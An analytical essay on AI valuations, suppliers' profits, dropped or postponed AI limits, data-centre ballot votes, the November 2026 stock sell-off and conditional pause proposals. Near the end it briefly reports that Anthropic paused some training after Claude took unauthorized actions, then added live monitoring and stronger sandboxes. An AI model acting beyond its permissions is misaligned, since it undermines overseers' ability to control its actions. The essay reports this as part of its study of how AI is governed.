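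On 4 December the shares rose another 4.1 percent, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, to about $126. With 18 billion shares, Anthropic was then worth about $2.28 trillion. The current business was still worth $227 billion on the earlier assumptions, so it made up 10 percent of the price, down from 15 percent. Investors had added more than $700 billion of growth value in just over two weeks.

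In April, the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) expected Anthropic to be worth $643 billion at the end of its first day of trading, and gave only a one-in-ten chance that it would be worth more than $1.04 trillion. It was worth $1.28 trillion, apparently on the lower count of shares. David Merkel, an investor quoted in the Reuters report, thought before the offering that Anthropic could reach $2 trillion but wondered whether it would stay there.

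None of this means the price is too high. Brightman declines to call it a bubble because the available figures are not enough to confirm or refute the assumptions behind the price. But an estimate of growth value from one day in November could easily be wrong by several hundred billion dollars a month later.

### OpenAI and the companies that supply it

OpenAI has published less about its finances and has no market price. EconoTimes reports that the company was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion from private investors, after lowering an earlier target. According to Xinhua, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before and nearly 20 percent below its internal target for the quarter.

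At a one-third margin and a 10 percent discount rate, that revenue would make the current business worth $167 billion, or 13 percent of the target valuation. Based on actual results, the share is again zero. OpenAI's operating loss in its latest quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, which implies an OpenAI loss of about $13.6 billion, although the two companies' accounting methods differ.

Companies that supply the AI developers already make large profits. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, reported net income of $65.3 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, or about $261 billion a year. If earnings stayed at that level forever, they would be worth $2.61 trillion at a 10 percent discount rate. Nvidia's market value was $3.03 trillion around 20 November, according to the Russian news report *Nvidia покинула топ-3 самых крупных компаний* (Николаев, 2026). On this calculation,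 current earnings justified 86 percent of the price.

Nvidia's shares fell another 7.8 percent on 4 December. If the price had not otherwise changed since November, this would have raised the portion of the price that current earnings account for to about 93 percent. At a discount rate of 8 percent, current earnings would be worth more than the company's entire market value. Investors may therefore expect Nvidia's profits to shrink.

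Microsoft, which runs one of the largest cloud-computing businesses, falls between the two groups. It earned about $102 billion in the year to June 2025. If it earned that much every year forever, those profits would be worth $1.02 trillion at a 10 percent discount rate, or 28 percent of its market value of $3.6 trillion in November 2026. The profit figure is old, and if profits have grown by a quarter since then, the share is about 35 percent. Much of that profit comes from office software and other products that would survive a limit on AI.

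| Company | Price | Annual earnings | Worth at 10% without growth | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its offering | $1.5 trillion | $22.7 billion, assumed | $227 billion | 15% |
| Anthropic, 4 December | $2.28 trillion | $22.7 billion, assumed | $227 billion | 10% |
| OpenAI, target valuation | $1.25 trillion | $16.7 billion, assumed | $167 billion | 13% |
| Microsoft, November | $3.6 trillion | $102 billion, year to June 2025 | $1.02 trillion | 28% |
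| Nvidia, November | $3.03 trillion | $261 billion, latest quarter times four | $2.61 trillion | 86% |

Brightman also contrasts the suppliers' profits, which are reported and measurable, with those of AI developers, which are still speculative. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after direct costs, and he points out that this margin is part of what the developers pay for computing. If the developers became more profitable, their suppliers could raise prices and take some of the gain. The largest developers can resist such increases because they buy so much and can have their own chips designed.

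Nvidia's profits are realized value for its shareholders, but they depend on its customers' expectations. Cloud companies and AI developers buy its chips because they expect to earn money with them later. If these customers lost confidence, Nvidia's revenue would fall quickly, and its current earnings would be a poor guide to its future earnings. Some of the money also goes back to AI developers as investment. Nvidia was one of seven business partners that together bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offering price.

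A rough calculation shows how much the buyers of these chips are counting on earning. Nvidia's sales to data centres were $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, or about $430 billion a year. If buildings, power and other equipment cost as much again, total investment is $860 billion a year. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10 percent return, each year's investment must bring in about $230 billion a year after running costs. Five years of investment at this rate would together have to bring in more than $1.1 trillion a year.

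Anthropic and OpenAI together have run-rate revenue of about $118 billion, before costs. The comparison leaves out the income that companies such as Google and Meta earn by using AI chips to improve search and advertising. The assumed cost of buildings and power could also be quite wrong. But the gap is wide enough that much of today's investment must depend on revenue that doesn't exist yet.

Suppliers can therefore have a strong interest in a technology before its developers make a profit, as the contractors for the Clinch River reactor did. Nvidia receives far more money than those contractors did, mainly from private customers, so Congress could not cut it off through a budget vote.

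### What the price leaves out

A company's share price reflects only what its owners expect to receive. Suppose a programmer pays $200 a month for an AI service that saves $2,000 worth of work. The programmer gets the remaining $1,800 of benefit now, even if the company is losing money, but none of it counts toward the company's revenue or share price. The realized share of AI's total value to society is therefore probably larger than these calculations suggest.

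Nobody has measured that benefit directly for Anthropic's customers, but their spending suggests that it is large. Damodaran counts 1,900 businesses that spend more than $1 million a year on Claude, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic told investors a typical customer was spending about nine times as much as the year before. Some of these customers may still be experimenting, and spending can fall in a recession. Five customers provide a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so decisions by a few companies could change that revenue considerably.

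Users may also depend more on AI than on any one company. Brightman describes software that sends each task to whichever model offers the best combination of price and quality. If a business using this software lost access to Claude, it could switch to a rival with little disruption. A limit on every company's models would disrupt that business much more, because no close substitute would remain.

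The split between current and future earnings is also changing quickly. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion. With the same margin and discount rate, the current business would have been worth about $19 billion in autumn 2025, compared with $227 billion a year later.

An AI company's revenue can grow without making its price less dependent on future earnings. In May 2026 Anthropic had run-rate revenue of $47 billion and a price of $965 billion, and its current business accounted for 16 percent of that price. By the November offering, run-rate revenue had risen 45 percent, but the price had risen 55 percent, so the current business's share had fallen to 15 percent. Shareholders had more realized value to defend than in May, but their anticipated value had grown faster.

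## Have limits set on AI before they applied held up?

Shareholders who pay mainly for growth have a reason to resist limits on future models. Governments and companies adopted several such limits that did not yet apply, either because no one had built the models they covered or because the rules had not taken effect. They later dropped or postponed most of these limits.

| Limit | Adopted | First applied | Outcome by December 2026 |
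|---|---|---|---|
| Google's pledge not to build AI weapons | June 2018 | 2018 | Removed in February 2025 |
| OpenAI's ban on military use | By March 2023 | Immediately | Dropped in January 2024 |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | September 2023 | Apparently never | Replaced in February 2026 |
| US reports on models above 10^26 operations | October 2023 | January 2024, to planned models | Revoked in January 2025 |
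| EU duties for models above 10^25 operations | 2024 | August 2025 | In force |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | 2024 | Due in August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 1047 | Passed by legislators in August 2024 | Never | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | In force |

### The US reporting threshold

Companies train a model by running vast numbers of multiplications and additions on specialized chips. Regulators use the total as a rough guide to how capable the model will be, because a company can estimate it before training starts. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and in practice achieves 40 percent of that. With 30,000 chips, training would take

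10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 8.3 million seconds,

or a little over three months.

No model known at the time was that large. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Leading developers were roughly quadrupling the computing they used each year, so they were likely to pass the threshold soon. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 3 passed it, but that model appeared in February 2025, four weeks after President Trump revoked the order.

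The order had already applied to companies' plans, though. Anyone developing such a model, or intending to, had to report its training, security and safety test results to the Commerce Department. The Biden administration said in January 2024 that it had begun to compel these reports. The order didn't require anyone to stop training, so it constrained only companies that would otherwise have kept this information secret.

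Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, along with dozens of other Biden orders. The revoking order states a general aim, to "unleash the potential of the American citizen", and its list of revoked orders begins with one on racial equity (Federal Register, 2025). Three days later, in a follow-up order, he told officials to review everything that agencies had done under the AI order (Federal Register, 2025). The law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *Two Weeks In*, connects the change to his campaign promises and to a policy of "dominance" in AI.

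The change of government explains the revocation of Biden's reporting rule better than any jump in the value of AI. Trump was undoing Biden's work across the whole government, and the reports cost companies little. Hopes of profit probably had some influence, since the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had backed Trump partly because they disliked Biden's AI policy. The rule was also easy to revoke because Biden had adopted it without a vote in Congress, so Trump didn't need one to drop it.

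### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. GPT-4 already exceeded the threshold when negotiators agreed on the law in December 2023, so the limit would clearly apply to existing companies.

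In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding EU rules. France wanted to protect Mistral, a French AI company that was about seven months old and had hardly any revenue. Mistral's value was almost entirely anticipated, yet three of the EU's largest governments supported it. They won some concessions but did not stop the rules.

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause of the EU AI Act, but its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August anyway. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its recent run rate. The 2026 amendments that weakened other parts of the Act also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcing it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*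 (2026). The rules probably survived partly because they require tests and safeguards that the leading developers say they already use.

The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU published it on 24 July 2026, with effect from 27 July, six days before the deadline (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). Stand-alone systems now have until December 2027, and systems built into products have until August 2028.

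Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the official reason, that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before the rules applied. This is at least partly true because the bodies writing the standards had missed their 2025 deadline. But companies can comply with the Act without using a published standard. More than a hundred civil-society groups attacked the wider package as a rollback of digital rights, and many critics blamed pressure from technology companies and the US government. European leaders had also become more worried about falling behind economically.

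Employers and banks were already getting value from such systems, so lawmakers postponed the limit just before it was due to apply. Germany had likewise postponed its limits on reactors in 2010. The later postponement is some of the better evidence in AI's short record for the timing claim.

The same amendments banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Both bans applied from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Such systems already had users, but legislators could see the victims, because in January 2026 people had used Grok to make sexualized pictures of real women.

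### California's two bills

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down, and would have barred them from releasing it if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or of at least $500 million in damage from certain severe harms.

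No model on sale was known to meet both tests, so the bill would have affected future products more than current ones. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investors still opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people used them. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The bill's supporters blamed industry lobbying for the veto.

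Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also singles out large models using the same threshold of 10^26, so his technical objection can't have been the main obstacle. The burden on companies had changed much more. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and bars them from punishing whistleblowers. It does not forbid them to release a dangerous model, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

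Better knowledge may also have helped the law pass, because experts Newsom appointed after the veto had recommended disclosure-based rules. The law took effect in January 2026, after some companies had already passed its threshold. It has remained in force for eleven months, but companies have given up little by obeying it.

### Promises about military use

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and that June it pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. In October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the certifications the contract required, so it may not have given up much.

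Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Margaret Mitchell, who used to help run Google's AI ethics team, said the company would now probably work on technology that could kill people.

By 2025 armies were using AI in Ukraine and Gaza, so its military value was visible, but the money in it was still small. In July the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, less than a thousandth of a year's revenue for Google's parent company. Rivalry and Silicon Valley's friendlier attitude towards the Pentagon probably mattered more than the immediate income.

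OpenAI loosened its limits earlier, when it expected less military business. Until 10 January 2024, its terms banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" uses. The new terms kept the ban on weapons but dropped the general ban on military use. OpenAI said that it wanted simpler rules and that some national-security work fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools it was building with a Pentagon research agency. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought the new wording was vague and pointed to the use of AI to choose targets in Gaza. OpenAI had few military customers to lose because its own terms had kept them out, so anticipated value was enough to make it drop the general ban. In December 2024, it announced a partnership with the weapons company Anduril to defend against drones.

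Anthropic has kept some limits despite government pressure. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then declared the company a risk to the military supply chain.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when language models were mostly chatbots. The policy committed Anthropic to introducing stronger safeguards if its models reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind.

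Part of this worked as intended. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports in its post on the later rewrite that these safeguards were feasible at reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

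The company was also loosening its commitments. Anthropic's list of versions (2026) shows that in October 2024 it doubled the time allowed between major rounds of tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the same month that the stronger safeguards took effect, it stopped requiring them to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by an employee, but it narrowed the standard just as the standard was about to apply.

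On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming difficult to rule out. Two weeks later it replaced the policy that set the threshold. The new version has no unconditional commitment to pause.

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the rewrite. First, tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results made a weak case for others to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it says this situation has not yet arisen. Firstpost reports that the company also told Business Insider it was responding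 to "heightened competition".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic simply broke its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth much. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to abandon it.

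Competition alone doesn't explain the change, because Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. At that time it hoped other companies and governments would join in before the most expensive safeguards became necessary, but by 2026 they mostly hadn't. Its revenue had grown from very little to billions of dollars a year, and its next models were worth far more to investors. These changes happened together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Still, Anthropic kept the commitment only until the threshold was close, and the commitment had required little of it before then.

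The current policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic must match them before going ahead. Neither rule applies in a close race with careless rivals, the case that most worries supporters of a pause. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

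### The threshold Anthropic has now met

One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost, or if it sees or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because of automation. If better algorithms and more computing together normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one and make training 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective.

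On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the report is about one model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

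From March 2025 until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration and said the company would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under that version, the November finding might have forced Anthropic to hold a model back. The current policy calls for outside review, new security research and closer monitoring of Anthropic's own AI development. It requires a delay only in the two situations described above.

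By November Anthropic had much more to lose from a delay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the October version of the same filing as a plan to build AI that improves itself, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed. He concludes that the company will not slow down alone. If he is right, shareholders are now paying in large part for the acceleration that the threshold was meant to guard against.

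### Autonomous weapons

States have not agreed on a binding limit for weapons that choose and attack targets with little or no human control, though they have discussed one for more than ten years under the conventional weapons treaty, which also contains the ban on blinding lasers. In 2023 they told a group of experts to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding the instrument's legal status (text reproduced by the United Nations, 2025). In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

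The treaty's members met in Geneva that November to decide what to do next. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Every decision needs consensus among 128 members. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that supporters of binding rules gave way on the last night and offered to negotiate an instrument whose legal force would be settled later. Russia rejected both the word "negotiate" and any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". At about 3:30 a.m., the text became a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

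The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the result a significant achievement for such a divided world. It goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, because members now aim to produce an instrument by 2028 rather than just its elements. The ICRC (2026) regretted that members had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument. Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the outcome non-committal and stresses that Russia and the United States can each still veto binding rules.

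Opposition to limits on AI-guided weapons began before the weapons' value was realized, though their current use in several wars may well have hardened it. The United States, Russia and Israel were resisting treaty talks in 2018, years before drones with AI guidance became common in Ukraine. They argued that existing law was enough, and they expected the weapons to be useful.

Farge reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the treaty, where no country would have a veto. Governments banned anti-personnel landmines that way in 1997. The United States and Russia never joined that ban, and they would probably stay out of a new one too.

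## When can advanced AI still be restrained politically?

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, which house the chips used to train and run AI. According to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026), they backed a restriction or a ban in all but one. Two days later, investors sold off technology shares, erasing more than $2 trillion of market value. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) attributes the fall to fear that a newly Democratic Congress and the states would restrict AI.

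### Buildings, not models

Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. Five communities there, including Piqua and Granville, banned data centres altogether, and four others, including Defiance, banned only those that draw over 25 megawatts. Illinois held seven votes, and all of them went against data centres, although some were only advisory.

None of these measures limits what an AI model may do or how much computing a company may use to train it. A developer that Piqua turns away can build in another town, another state or another country. Even a building that obeys the 25-megawatt limit could train a very large model. Suppose each chip, with its cooling and other equipment, uses 2 kilowatts, so that the building can run 12,500 chips. At the speed assumed earlier for a training run, they would need

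10^26 ÷ (12,500 × 4 × 10^14) = 20 million seconds,

or about 230 days, to reach the threshold in California's SB 53. Local bans would slow the development of AI only if so many places adopted them that companies ran short of sites or power.

In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) lists voters' concerns as electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. Trapnell adds water, land and noise, so most voters were probably not trying to slow advanced AI.

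The votes partly fit the timing claim, because they stopped new data centres and left existing ones alone. Ohio has more than 200 in operation, and 71 percent of Ohioans in an October poll favoured a temporary ban on building more. But nobody asked voters to close a working data centre, so the results can't show that they would have refused. The towns also gave up very little of AI's value, realized or anticipated. A chatbot works equally well wherever its chips are, so residents of a town that bans data centres can still use it, though the town loses some construction work and tax revenue.

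### Did the vote cause the fall in share prices?

On Thursday 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, and the S&P 500, which covers large American companies across industries, fell 4.4 percent. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, reports that Nvidia lost 9.3 percent, the rival chip designer AMD 17.3 percent, and the power equipment maker GE Vernova 7.5 percent. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet, which pay for many of the data centres, lost only 2 to 4 percent each.

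Economists would test the link to the election with an *event study*. They estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, use this to predict the return on the day of the event, and subtract the prediction from what happened:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

Here β measures how strongly the shares usually respond to the market, and α is their average return on a day when the market doesn't move. Suppose Nvidia has a β of 1.5 and an α of zero. With the market down 4.4 percent, Nvidia should have fallen 6.6 percent. It fell 9.3 percent, so its abnormal return was −2.7 percent.

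That figure is probably too small. AI companies make up so much of the S&P 500 that news about AI moves the whole index, so subtracting the market's fall removes part of the effect. If the election caused the entire fall in the market, its effect on Nvidia was the full 9.3 percent. A better test would compare similar companies with different exposure to the limits, such as developers with many planned sites in Texas and developers building mainly abroad. It would also leave out companies with important news of their own, such as AppLovin, an advertising firm whose stock rose 31 percent that Thursday after it reported good results.

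The choice of days matters even more. Most results were known by Wednesday morning, and share prices rose that day. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies gained 3 percent on Wednesday and lost 3.4 percent on Thursday. Over the two days it changed by a factor of

1.03 × 0.966 ≈ 0.995,

a loss of half a percent. NPR's explanation is that investors were first relieved that control of Congress was not in doubt and then began to think about the consequences. This is plausible, but it would be easy to tell a similar story about almost any two days.

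There are other explanations for the fall. The Nasdaq was almost 7 percent below its October record before Thursday, and investors had been questioning whether spending on AI would pay off soon. Tesla and SpaceX fell particularly sharply, partly because investors feared that Democrats would investigate Elon Musk's companies. Interest rates are a less likely cause. The yield on ten-year government bonds fell that day from 4.90 to 4.84 percent, and the news on unemployment claims and productivity was good.

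The pattern across companies fits the election explanation fairly well. When a town blocks a data centre, a chip supplier loses a sale, but Microsoft at least saves the cost of building it. *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (Damodaran, 2026) calls the election a catalyst and argues that the interests of suppliers, builders and AI developers are starting to diverge. But suppliers' shares would also fall furthest if investors expected less spending on AI, regardless of the election result.

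Even if the election caused the whole fall, the size of the fall doesn't show how likely investors thought a crackdown was. The Nasdaq-100, which covers the largest companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 6.4 percent. Investors must have raised their estimate of the chance of a national ban on new data centres by about 21 percentage points if a ban would cut the index's value by 30 percent, or by about 43 points if it would cut it by only 15 percent.

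| Date | Nasdaq Composite at close | Explanation given in reports |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November | About 25,730 | Relief at a clear election result |
| 5 November | 24,315 | Fear of limits on AI and data centres |
| 6 November | 24,579 | Investors buying back AI shares |
| 19 November | 23,879 | Fear of higher interest rates |
| 27 November | 24,130 | Bargain-hunting |
| 1 December | 24,800 | Recovery in AI shares |
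| 4 December | 24,187 | OpenAI's flat revenue and bad news about Nvidia |

Mollman (2026) reported in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* that the investment manager Dan Ives thought investors had overreacted. By 11 November the S&P 500 had recovered nearly all its losses from the previous week's sell-off, according to *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%* (Choe, 2026). Investors had evidently decided that the election would do little lasting damage.

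Share prices fell again on 19 November, which Xinhua (2026) attributed to the prospect of higher interest rates in *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade*. The next day Nvidia's shares fell 14 percent, more than they had on 5 November, according to Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. Capital Economics expected further falls, while Goldman Sachs still forecast that the S&P 500 would reach 8,700, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic’s record IPO*.

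In late November, Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 were heading for their worst November since 2008. AI shares then recovered for a few days, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026), but fell again on 4 December. The Nasdaq closed that day 6 percent below its level before the sell-off of 5 November. Xinhua did not mention regulation among the reasons for the decline.

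### What have Congress and the states done since?

*Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reports that a national moratorium on data centres had few supporters in Congress in July. Members preferred to address electricity costs. *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (News From The States, 2026) reports that the House voted overwhelmingly to make state regulators consider charging data centres for the power they use. On 30 September Senate Democrats blocked the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to shield households from these costs that was associated with the Ohio Republican Jon Husted. *Dems deny GOP a midterm win by blocking Husted data center bill* (Sivak and Merino, 2026) presents the block mainly as an election tactic. Sherrod Brown, who had called Husted "the face of data centers", then won his seat.

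After the election, a moratorium on data center construction gained support in both parties. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, urged his colleagues to adopt one before they lost their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). On 17 November a group of House Democrats called for a vote on a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The bill, quoted in Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026), would halt construction until "legislation is enacted that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". Unlike the local measures, it connects data center construction to the risks of AI itself.

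The bill's prospects are still poor. Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Daily on Energy* that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for energy, remained firmly opposed on 18 November. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but President Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The day after the sell-off, Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his preferred term for AI.

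Texas may act sooner. Its governor-elect, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, promised to immediately halt new data-centre approvals until the state has protections for electricity and water. Wells Fargo estimates that Texas has 27 percent of planned US data-centre capacity. If the state blocked all of it and developers moved half elsewhere, the country would lose about 14 percent of its planned capacity. That would probably raise the cost of computing and delay some projects, but it would not stop companies from training better models.

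### Do expected profits defend a technology as current ones do?

Shares can make a distant profit feel like money people already have. NPR points out that ordinary Americans own AI companies through pension funds and 401(k) retirement accounts. A retiree who sells shares for cash this year has already realized part of AI's anticipated value, even though the company may not earn the matching profit until the 2030s.

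This gives politicians a way to defend AI before it has made a profit. On 5 November Trump told Americans that their 401(k)s had fallen because of the election. Someone with $50,000 in a fund that follows the S&P 500 lost $2,200 that day, and may well have felt the loss more strongly than they would have felt an equal gain.

But people also pay electricity bills. Suppose unlimited construction of data centres would permanently raise a household's bill by $15 a month. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the increase has a present value of $180 ÷ 0.05 = $3,600. If a moratorium would prevent the increase but permanently lower share prices by 4.4 percent, a household with $50,000 in shares would lose $2,200 and should prefer the moratorium. A household with $200,000 in shares would lose $8,800 and should prefer the data centres. A household with no shares has no such reason to defend the data centres,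 and most voters hold only a small part of AI's expected gain.

Large investors have much more at stake and can organize more easily. Musk spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to elect Republicans and failed, but he had several reasons for supporting them, so his spending isn't a clean measure of how hard the AI industry fights. An analysis that Mollman cites found that members of Congress who supported data centres were more likely to lose their seats than those who opposed them. That evidence is also weaker than it seems, because Republicans were friendlier to data centres and lost heavily across the country for many reasons.

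Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to resist limits, but evidently not all of them do. On the earlier assumptions, an employee with $2 million of Anthropic shares at the offering price would lose about $155,000 if a one-year delay applied to every company. In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including some senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They were a small minority of the companies' staff, and they asked for the means to slow down rather than for an immediate halt.

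Support based on expected profits is also less stable than support based on current benefits. Nvidia's shares lost 47.5 percent of their value between 6 October and 20 November, without any new federal law against AI. After a crash, a shareholder who was counting on growth may have much less to defend, while a programmer who finds an AI tool useful still has it. Damodaran estimates annual revenue from AI products and services at about $250 billion, which he considers small compared with the money already invested. If revenue doesn't catch up, some of AI's richest supporters may lose interest.

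A crash could have the opposite effect on governments. AI investment has contributed to American economic growth, which reached an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter. Officials who fear a recession may be less willing to limit AI while share prices are falling.

The November results suggest that expected profits attracted wealthy defenders for AI but not many voters. They don't show whether current benefits would have attracted more voters, because no measure threatened to take a working AI service away from its users. A ban on Claude or ChatGPT would be a much better test, and would very likely meet more public resistance.

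### What did Anthropic say about a pause?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, discusses AI systems that could design their own successors. Favaro and Clark want the world to be able to slow or temporarily stop the most advanced development so that society and safety research could keep up. This position was more conditional than several headlines in June 2026 suggested when they reported that Anthropic had called for a pause in AI development.

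Favaro and Clark expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. An agreement would also need to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark didn't propose answers, but said Anthropic would research these questions.

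Favaro and Clark think verification would be harder than it was for nuclear missiles, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and the same chips have other uses. A company that kept training in secret could take the lead. Arms-control inspections took decades to develop, and they don't think the world has that long. They accept that Anthropic could pause immediately on its own, but argue that this would mostly change which company was ahead.

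This promise is fairly easy to make, since it requires nothing of Anthropic unless its rivals also agree. Fortune (2026) noted that three of the main companies were approaching public share offerings, which made a common pause seem unlikely. A conditional promise could still be useful. If each company would stop when the others did, the main obstacle would be the lack of a trusted way to check that they had stopped, and governments could help provide one.

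Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might also prevent labs from agreeing to pause. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, because such agreements usually harm customers. A government that wanted a pause could order one or exempt the labs' agreement from the law.

Later in the summer, Anthropic paused training in some environments after Claude took unauthorized actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). During the pause, it added live monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes, the isolated computer systems in which models run. It also said, more urgently than in June, that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) wanted predictable,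 verifiable pacing across the industry instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". The pause was real restraint, but it was narrow, and Anthropic could end it whenever it chose.

### Should restraint come now, later or not at all?

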